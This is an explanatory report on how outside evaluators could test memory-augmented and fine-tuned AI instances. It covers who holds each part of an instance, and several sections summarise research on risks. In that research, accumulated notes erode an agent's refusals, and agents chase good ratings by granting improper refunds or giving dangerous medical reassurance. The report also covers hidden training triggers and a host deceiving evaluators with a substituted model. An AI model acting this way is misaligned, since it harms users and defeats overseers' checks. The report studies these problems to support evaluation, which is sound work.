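# Outside Testing of Adapted AI Systems: Access to Users' Memory-Augmented and Fine-Tuned Instances

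## What an adapted AI instance is and who holds its parts

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude) sets the weights in training. The base model is the model as the developer releases it. Once in use, the assistant saves notes on earlier conversations, draws on a company's documents and follows instruction files written by staff. Sometimes a customer retrains the weights on private data. The adaptation state is everything stored after release that changes how one copy of the system behaves. An adapted instance is a base model running together with one user's or customer's adaptation state.

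In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make a related distinction between a model, which is the trained artefact, and a system, which is an application that combines the model with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. An adapted instance is a system in this sense, with its own history. Two instances of the same base model can answer the same question differently, and either may differ from the model its developer tested.

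External evaluators are government bodies and independent organisations that test AI systems they did not build. They can usually get a base model by asking one company, but several parties hold parts of an adapted instance, and the model's developer may be unable to see most of it.

### How a system changes without a new release

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Microsoft says the models in its cloud are stateless and store no prompts or outputs. To give an assistant a memory, software saves text outside the model and later adds it to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

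Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for companies that build applications on Claude, is a simple example of this mechanism. Claude gets a directory of files and six commands for viewing, creating, editing and removing them. At the start of a task, Claude sends a command to view the directory. The customer's application fetches the files and returns their contents as text, and it writes new notes when Claude sends commands to do so during the task. The files stay on storage that the customer controls, although their contents pass through the model each time it reads them. Almost any kind of storage can be used. Docker's *Memory Tool*, for agents that run on a user's own computer, keeps a database file on that machine by default, while Supermemory, an outside company, offers to store Claude's memory files as documents in its own service.

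In consumer products, the developer usually holds the memory. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reads a user's past chats and writes a digest of them. Thurrott, a technology news site, dates the launch of a more capable version to 4 June 2026. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process takes a note that a user is going to Singapore in July and rewrites it in the past tense after the trip. The adaptation state can therefore change without anyone editing it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary on the settings page may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not include every factor that shaped the reply. Users who want to hand over their ChatGPT memory for testing therefore can't be sure that what they provide is complete.

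Workplace memory makes it even harder to tell where one user's instance ends. In the version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, Anthropic shares memory from public channels across the whole workspace, and Claude saves some of those notes without being asked. A decision the data engineers recorded can therefore affect what Claude tells the analysts.

A document index works like memory, but it draws on the customer's files instead of the assistant's notes. The software cuts documents into passages and stores each with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. The index changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document.

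Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, loads files of standing instructions when it starts. Some are project files, which a team shares through its code repository, and others are local files, which only one person has. Skill files work in much the same way. They contain written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached, that the model opens when it needs them for a task. OpenAI stores reusable prompts on its servers, but it will shut down this feature on 30 November 2026 and advises customers to move the text into their own application code.

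Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The customer supplies examples, often pairs of prompts and good answers, and further training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come closer to the examples. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the base model multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model multiplies it by *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or roughly 0.4% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends the adapter for cost and for small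 training sets, and full fine-tuning where quality matters most. Because an adapter is a set of corrections to one specific base model, whoever holds the adapter still needs that model's weights to run the adapted version.

Fine-tuning can also go on indefinitely. Microsoft's cloud can save a deployed model's prompts and outputs so that the customer can build new training sets from them. Microsoft says customers can also copy a fine-tuned model to another region or subscription within their own account and train the copy further. Deleting the original does not affect the copy. One firm may therefore run several slightly different versions of the same fine-tuned model.

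Anthropic's memory tool works with every Claude model from the fourth generation on, but fine-tuning of closed models lags behind the newest releases. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new users on 7 May 2026 and to lapsed users on 2 July, and it will accept no new jobs from active customers after 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned there will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still describes the service for Gemini. In May 2026, Microsoft announced general availability of one form of fine-tuning for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, but it admits customers by invitation only. For older models, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, told existing customers that they could keep training their versions,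 and Microsoft had already promised to keep fine-tuned models running after the base model's retirement. New fine-tuning of OpenAI's models will probably happen mostly in other companies' clouds, where OpenAI sees much less of it.

### Who holds what

A cloud host is a company that runs other companies' models on its own machines and rents out access. Each customer gets a tenant, an account whose contents other customers cannot reach. In the two large services whose terms are clearest on this point, the model's developer cannot reach them either. For Amazon Bedrock, its model service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates. AWS's *Data protection* states that developers cannot enter those accounts and so cannot see logs, prompts or outputs. Microsoft gives customers the same assurance about OpenAI and adds that the models it hosts have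 no runtime connection to the companies that made them.

The customer's control is also limited. A firm that fine-tunes a model on Bedrock keeps its training files in its own storage, but the finished model goes into storage that AWS controls, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. The firm can encrypt that model with a key it manages. Customers may be unable to move a model they have fine-tuned on a provider's platform. Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, said that customers could use and delete such a model but not download it.

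The table shows the usual arrangement for closed models. Contracts differ, and retention terms and encryption keys can limit what a host can read.

| Part | What is stored | Where it usually sits | Who can read or copy it | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights | Developer's servers, or a copy in a cloud host's accounts | Developer; the host stores its copy | Paying customers, through developer or host |
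| Memory in a consumer product | Past chats, saved facts, digests of them | Developer's servers | Developer; the user sees a partial summary | User and developer |
| Memory in a customer's application | Text files or database records | Customer's servers, a user's machine or an outside memory service | Customer or user; the outside service, if there is one | Customer or user, with a model attached |
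| Document index | Passages and their vectors | Customer's cloud tenant or own systems | Customer; the host, within its terms | Customer |
| Adapter or fine-tuned weights | Small matrices, or a full set of altered weights | Cloud host's storage, reserved for one customer | The host stores it; the customer can sometimes copy it within the tenant, often not download it | Customer, on the host's machines |
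| Instruction and skill files | Plain text and scripts | Staff laptops and shared code repositories | The user; the team, for shared files | User |
| Material for continued training | Saved prompts and outputs, successive versions of the weights | Customer's cloud tenant | Customer; the host, within its terms | Customer, on the host's machines |

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, are the exception. A firm that adapts one on its own computers can hold every part itself. The developer then holds no part of the adapted instance and may not know it exists.

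### An example: the drug-discovery firm

In an invented example, a drug discovery firm gives its chemists an assistant built on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. The firm has trained an adapter on its private laboratory results and stores the adapter in its tenant at a cloud host. A separate company runs the memory store, which holds eight months of the assistant's notes on which syntheses failed, which compounds killed cultured cells, and how each chemist likes an answer. The chemists' laptops hold instruction files, including one on how to operate a program that plans chemical reactions.

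When a chemist asks a question, the laptop loads its instruction files and the application fetches the relevant notes from the memory company. The question, files and notes go to the cloud host as one prompt. The host runs the base model with the adapter and sends back an answer, perhaps with a request to save another note.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether this assistant gives more help with dangerous chemistry than the base model does. The adapter may have improved the assistant's predictions of toxicity. The notes may fill gaps that would have stopped a newcomer, and the planning program may turn a vague suggestion into a workable one. Any of these parts could be harmless alone, so the evaluator has to test the assistant with all three in place.

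The developer can supply the base model and inspect its weights, but it has never seen the adapter, the notes or the laptop files. The cloud host stores the base model and the adapter but receives only fragments of the notes, in prompts. The memory company has all the notes but not the model. The firm comes closest to having the complete assistant because it can run all of it, but it cannot inspect the base model's weights or copy them for anyone else.

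With the firm's permission, an evaluator could question the assistant on a chemist's laptop. That would be a real test of the adapted instance, but a black-box one, limited to inputs and outputs. A white-box test would also examine the weights and the activity inside the model. Questioning the assistant could also change the instance, since it may save notes about the evaluator's questions and use them in the next session. A clean, repeatable test needs a copy of the instance, with the adapter, notes and files all captured at the same moment and the same version of the base model. Making that copy would require three companies to cooperate and access to several laptops.

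Investigators of AI failures face the same division. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list the evidence an inquiry might want, including training data, weights, document indexes, tool records and the contents of a chip's memory, and note that no single investigator typically has access to all of it. In their hypothetical case, a financial adviser's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, which holds the fine-tuning data, traces the fault to poisoned examples with high confidence. The advisory firm reconstructs part of the story from its logs. The regulator, which has only the outputs, cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs, and later learns that the model has been replaced. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tried their framework on a body of real investigations,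 and their hypothetical case is little evidence of how often such inquiries fail. The drug-discovery firm's case is harder in one respect, because even the developer does not hold the fine-tuned part.

### Who the external evaluators are

Several governments now have a testing body. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and has focused on national security since 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models.

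A small group of independent organisations works alongside them. METR measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on auditing for safety and security. How closely any of them can examine a system depends largely on what developers agree to.

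Most of this work has concerned models, before or soon after release. Hurel and colleagues define third-party evaluation as the assessment of a model, distinct from checks on whether a deployed system meets the rules of its sector. They note that testers typically receive unfinished development versions before release. Evaluation after release looks for new risks and checks whether safeguards hold, but they still describe it as evaluation of the model in use. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) similarly find that evaluation across machine learning remains mainly offline and before deployment. Their position paper gives no count of tests, but it lists who usually has access to what: a company's own teams see the inside of the system, regulators and trusted auditors see some of it, and outside researchers and ordinary users see only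 its behaviour.

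## Whether adapted instances need testing of their own

External evaluators mostly test base models rather than the adapted instances that the public mostly uses. Anyone who wants evaluators to have access to users' instances has to defend three claims: that adaptation can raise a system's dangerous capabilities or weaken its safe behaviour, that tests of the base model do not reliably show how large that change could be, and that the developer's own checks do not catch what those tests miss.

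Opponents of access can accept that adaptation changes a system and still reject access. They would have evaluators test the base model as hard as they can and fine-tune it towards dangerous capabilities. They would also require a safety margin, a gap between the model's measured capability and the level that counts as dangerous, large enough to cover anything users might add. Nobody would then need to read a user's memory files. The evidence supports this argument fairly well for capability, at least for some models, but very little for behaviour.

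### What notes alone can add to capability

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, measured how much a model can improve from text while its weights stay fixed. They used one language model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and the Curator adds them as short entries to a playbook that goes into the prompt next time.

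The main test was AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to complete errands. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, the plain agent averaged 42.4%, while an agent that built its playbook as it worked, without an answer key, averaged 59.5%. For GPT-5.1, on the easier tasks only, the average rose from 54.2% to 65.8%. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, a playbook built from 1,000 training cases raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 75.2% to 90.2%.

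The gains were uneven. On a task of labelling financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.4 points when it built its playbook without an answer key, and another model lost 10.8 points using an older memory method. In one AppWorld run, a model that rewrote its whole memory at every step shrank it from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. Longer use therefore doesn't guarantee a more capable instance.

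All of these tasks were harmless, so the numbers can't be applied to weapons or hacking. Zhang and colleagues found their method most useful for work that requires detailed domain knowledge, complex tools or strategies specific to one environment. Laboratory chemistry and network intrusion both fit that description. It would be surprising if notes helped with errands and diagnosis but never with either of these, though how much they would help is unknown.

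Better methods also arrive after a model's tests are over, so a test that used the best memory technique of October 2025 would have been out of date by January 2026. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which appeared three months after the playbook study, describes a method that lets an agent revise both its context and the procedure for building it. The reported training ran 13.6 times faster than the playbook method's and reached higher training accuracy.

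### How ordinary use can weaken safe behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended safety losses. In one experiment, a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through three rounds of software repairs and kept notes on strategies it distilled from its attempts. The researchers then tested the agent with a standard set of requests for harmful code. Adding the notes to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

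In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for assistants in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the feedback on them, and was followed by a new query. None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without a history. When given one, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose, in more than 60% of cases, actions that had scored well before but hurt the user or the business. One medical assistant, whose memory favoured reassurance, told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the rate is evidence that memory can cause unsafe actions, but weak evidence of how often it does so in real use.

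They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see when the change sets in. The agent's answers stayed safe for roughly the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The researchers used only ten test queries at each checkpoint, so the exact round matters less than how abruptly the agent changed. A clean test result from round 50 would no longer have described the agent ten rounds later.

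Safety declined more gradually when the weights changed. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. Their safety scores fell as training went on, even though the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Remedies recovered only part of the loss. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%.

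Most of these agents were research prototypes on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Commercial assistants may hold up better, and the study gives no rates for them in live use. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that a model's safe behaviour depends on its weights alone, regardless of the text it accumulates.

### The case for testing only the base model

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how others later change the model, so it has a strong reason to estimate the worst change in advance. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of its open-weight models should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify them.

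*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had placed below High, the danger level at which it requires stronger safeguards.

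In biology, they trained the model to stop refusing, search the web well and handle specialist material. The released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. It remained worse than the experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others.

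The training barely improved the model's hacking. The model practised on 264 puzzles, and its improvement on the professional-level ones was within statistical error. Without hints, every version scored 0% on simulated computer networks. Several other methods of drawing out performance each added at most four points. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

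This is good evidence that testing the base model can sometimes settle the matter, but it also shows how demanding the test has to be. Much of the biology gain came from the loss of refusals and from the browsing tool, so a margin calculated from the released version's scores would have been largely fictitious. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that safeguards on a released product can hide what the model can do. It recommends testing "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse, as one way to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It also classes custom fine-tuning as white-box access, and external evaluators often get only black-box access, so they usually can't run such a demanding test without the developer's help.

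The estimate can also come out too low. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were simple and they did no extra pre-training. They also don't report a test with months of accumulated notes. Many of the model's hacking failures involved misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, and notes might help correct these mistakes. The playbooks in the AppWorld study contain similar advice about tools and strategies. Nobody knows whether a long-running memory would have raised the hacking scores, but it is reasonable to check before treating the result as a maximum.

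### How the answer depends on the tail

An invented case makes the margin argument easier to examine. Suppose evaluators treat a score of 50% on some test as dangerous, and the base model scores 30% after their best efforts to draw out its abilities. Adaptation adds 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An instance crosses the line if its gain *G* is more than 20 points. If gains follow a normal distribution, then

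P(*G* > 20) = P(*Z* > (20 − 5)/5) = P(*Z* > 3) ≈ 0.00135,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. About 0.135% of instances cross the line, or 1,350 in a million.

That answer depends almost entirely on the assumption about the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, very large gains. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share above 50% | Instances per million |
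|---|---|---|
| Uniform gains, mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Normal gains, mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| Student's *t* gains with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation | 0.69% | 6,900 |
| Exponential gains, mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 1.83% | 18,300 |
| Normal gains for 99% of instances; the other 1% average 25 points, with the same standard deviation | 0.98% | 9,750 |
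| Normal gains as before, but the base model's true score is 35% | 2.28% | 22,750 |

The first four rows have the same mean and standard deviation, but their answers range from zero to more than 18,000. An evaluator who had measured only the mean and standard deviation could not tell which row applied. Under the uniform distribution, no gain exceeds about 13.7 points, so no instance comes near the line. The exponential distribution makes large gains far more likely.

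In the row where 1% of instances are specialists, the average gain across all instances is 5.2 points and the standard deviation is 5.4, both similar to the ordinary case. An evaluator who drew 50 instances at random would have about a 60% chance of missing every specialist. In the last row, the testers of the base model missed 5 points that it could have scored, and the number of dangerous instances is about 17 times what they calculated.

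One response is to widen the margin. With the danger line at 50%, keeping the share below one in a million under the normal assumption requires a gap of about 29 points, so the base model may score no more than 21%. Under the exponential assumption, the gap has to be about 69 points, so even a base score of 0% would be too high.

The playbook results give a rough sense of scale. DeepSeek-V3.1's average gain on AppWorld was 17.1 points, which would take an instance from 30% to 47.1%. The gain on the hardest AppWorld measure was 27.3 points, which would take the same instance to 57.3%, past the threshold. However, evaluators could build playbooks themselves during the base test. The base score would then include part of the gain, and only what a particular user adds beyond that would count against the margin.

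Two features of real use don't fit the calculation. The model treats gains as random draws, but someone who intends harm will look for the adaptations that help most. For that person, the relevant figure is the largest gain a capable team can achieve, which the OpenAI researchers tried to estimate, not the average user's gain. Gains also aren't independent. If thousands of people install the same skill file, the gains in all their instances will rise or fall together. However, most owners of an instance above the line don't want to hurt anyone, so most of the 1,350 dangerous instances would not be used for attacks.

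### What margins OpenAI states

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, commits it to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but gives no number for them. As an example of a margin, the framework says that OpenAI has treated models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

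In August 2026 OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, then an upcoming model. Preliminary test results were strong enough that the company said it could not rule out Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. That precaution is sensible, but it deals with uncertainty about the model itself and doesn't reserve a set number of points for what customers will add later.

The same framework gives a reason to doubt the margin argument. OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because the software and techniques around the model keep improving. If so, a margin has to cover capabilities the testers failed to draw out as well as any that users add.

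Some models have already reached a capability threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry by the summer of 2025. Once a model reaches a threshold, safety depends on refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Ordinary work can weaken refusals, as it did in the programming agent.

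OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main document on severe risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting it because models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes.

### When private material defeats the margin

A margin fails when a user has data or skills that the testers lacked and that bear directly on the dangerous task. The invented drug-discovery firm, with its private results and its record of failed syntheses, is such a user. Despite their budget, Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on. Compared with experts, their model remained weakest at finding errors in protocols, and a model could plausibly learn that skill from a firm's record of failed experiments. They also note that fine-tuning for general science can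 produce dangerous capability as a by-product, so the firm could create it without intending to.

The firm's chemists already know what their records contain, so an assistant that returns this information to them adds less danger than its score suggests. But the risk grows when the instance reaches someone without their training, such as a thief or a new employee with a grudge. A test of the base model would miss that risk, because the danger comes from the firm's knowledge in a form a novice can use.

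The margin argument is much stronger in ordinary cases. Most people's adaptation state is preferences, meeting notes and house style, none of which gives a model dangerous capabilities. If the base model is also far below the danger threshold, and the testers had more expertise and computing power than any likely user, testing individual instances would add little. The 2025 hacking results for gpt-oss-120b fit this description. A sensible evaluator would therefore use limited access for the few customers with specialist data in dangerous fields, and for models near the threshold. For everyone else, a well-run test of the base model is probably enough to assess capability.

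### Why behaviour has no comparable margin

Developers can leave a margin for later increases in a system's capability, but they cannot do this in the same way for its tendency to refuse, to be honest or to protect the user's interests. The programming agent's refusal rate was near-perfect before it had notes, so no developer could have demanded much more, yet the rate later fell.

The customer-service and medical cases are a bigger problem for the margin argument. Capability scores at least indicate an adapted instance's starting point, but in these cases a base-model test would have ranked all seven models equal and given no indication that Gemini 2.5 Pro would do worst and GPT-5 best once they had a history to draw on.

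Defenders of base-model testing can argue that it is enough to ask whether the model could do serious harm if every refusal disappeared. The gpt-oss study was set up this way, and the argument is sound for a model well below the danger level. It doesn't work for Astra, which is already above that level for cybersecurity. It also doesn't cover harms that take no special ability, such as giving improper refunds or reassuring someone who needs an ambulance.

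Evaluators can also write memories or let them accumulate, then watch how the base model behaves with them, as Shao and colleagues did. This tests whether a kind of failure is possible, but it doesn't reveal which of a million real instances has already failed. The refund example suggests that a single incident can determine whether an instance fails.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the sources of variation multiply as testing moves from a model to a system. Mallen did not dismiss behavioural tests, and he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they cheat on tasks, aren't pursuing long-term goals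 of their own. But that evidence concerns a general disposition, while the failures in the memory experiments were local and came from an instance's own history.

OpenAI's written standards are also less developed here. In its framework, most of the levels for loss of control and the whole approach to harmful manipulation are "exploratory". The company believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. If that is right, evidence of manipulation will appear in the adapted instances.

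### Whether the developer's checks close the gap

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Customers add most of their adaptation state after these reviews, so the reviews can't cover it.

OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. In ChatGPT, where it also stores users' memories, it can observe more real adapted instances than any outside evaluator could. When a developer holds the memory and monitors the conversations, outsiders have less reason to inspect individual instances, though they still have to take the developer's word for what it finds. However, OpenAI still cannot see into customers' accounts in Microsoft's cloud or into machines where firms run open-weight models themselves.

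A developer also interprets its own rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy. Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, an adapted instance could meet the missing condition months after release, because customers add persistent memory, tools and standing instructions to make an agent work longer on its own. The developer's decision about safeguards would stand until somebody tested the system again.

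## What outside evaluators can reach by agreement with developers

So far, most outside testing of AI systems has depended on the developer's consent and on an agreement about what the testers will see. Such an agreement can cover four kinds of access, and testers may get a lot of one kind and none of another.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box, with grey-box access in between giving a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Information about the model includes the make-up of its training data, the developer's own test results and the design of its safeguards. Access to adaptation state means being able to run or copy the memories, adapters, indexes and instruction files behind a particular instance. Access to users' records covers their conversations, uploads, logs and account details, whether or not these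 affect how the system behaves.

Records and adaptation state overlap. A transcript that a company keeps only to investigate abuse is just a record, but it also becomes part of the adaptation state once software turns it into a memory.

A tester can have the whole model but none of the adaptation state or records. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and read or retrain every weight, but they won't learn anything from it about the notes and adapters that a bank has added to its own copy. The chemists in the invented drug-discovery firm have the adapter and the notes but can't see the base model's weights.

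### Three access levels and where adaptation state would fit

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues tried to make it concrete by dividing access into three dimensions (the model, information about it, and time) and combining them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

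| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without refusals or safety filters; the model's raw reasoning | System prompt, available tools, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
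| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Settings for tools and data connections; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of internal activity; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective; direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

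Outside evaluators have often not had even the first level of access. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test the model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they thought developers could clearly provide the second level of access.

None of the levels includes users' adaptation state. The closest items cover how the developer sets up a system, such as its system prompt and tools. At the third level, evaluators also learn how the agent software filters outside sources of knowledge, but they still would not know which documents a particular firm has given its assistant.

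Charnock and colleagues say in a footnote that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for evaluating models that customers can fine-tune, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. With this access, an evaluator can imitate what customers might do, but still can't see what has happened to a particular customer's instance.

Adaptation state therefore needs its own dimension. At the lowest level, an evaluator would get only a description of what kinds of state an instance has, how old they are and where they came from. At the second level, the evaluator could use the live instance through its normal interface. The third level would provide a frozen copy that the evaluator could run repeatedly, and the fourth would provide a frozen copy with the history of how its memories and weights changed. More testing time helps much less without a frozen copy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can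 change between a 20-day test and its release, and an adapted instance can change even during the test.

### Whether more queries can replace deeper access

A developer that refuses white-box access might offer more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied when this trade works. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had, and ran each combination 64 times.

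Their first audit measured fairness. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two classes, and had the probe estimate the gap between the average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's prediction for input *x*, *a* is the group, and E is the average. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, larger sets of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

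One would expect this because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. If an auditor splits *n* queries equally between the groups, compares the averages, and finds that about half the predictions in each group are positive, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000.

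The second audit looked for cheating by the developer. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's response to a query with its response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while keeping the model's confidence similar. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

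The probe stayed at about 0.50 when it had only the predictions, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. Extra data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and a public collection of transcripts labelled as honest or lying. On average, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing, except in the Mistral model, where deeper layers kept improving the score and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

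The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts often lowered the score on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the kind they were trained on.

Charnock and colleagues concluded that different kinds of access can't generally replace one another. Some faults, such as a hidden trigger planted in training, are very hard to find from outputs even if the evaluator has all the training data. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that whether one kind of access can replace another depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant treats two groups of customers differently should probably choose a large query budget over access to the model's internals, but one who suspects doctored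 answers should not accept extra queries in place of that access.

The host of an adapted instance could deceive an evaluator by answering from the base model with an empty memory, and the replies might look plausible. Goyal and colleagues swapped inputs rather than models, so their experiment is only a rough guide to how hard such a substitution would be to detect.

The experiments on small classifiers support only limited conclusions about frontier models. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters. A yes-or-no prediction carries much less information than a page of text, so black-box access to a language model may reveal more than these experiments suggest. The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar classifiers with known faults, and no evaluator has that many versions of Claude with known faults. The language-model experiment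 is more realistic, but the lies in its training transcripts came from models instructed to deceive. The overall pattern is believable, but the exact number of queries that a given level of access can replace will probably differ for frontier models.

The study also did not include adaptation state among the resources it varied. Queries can replace deeper access only when the outputs contain the information the evaluator needs, and even a million extra queries to a base model cannot recover a note that exists only in one firm's memory store.

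### From remote tests to the Hugging Face investigation

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an older kind of agreement. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. This was roughly AL1 access to the model. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

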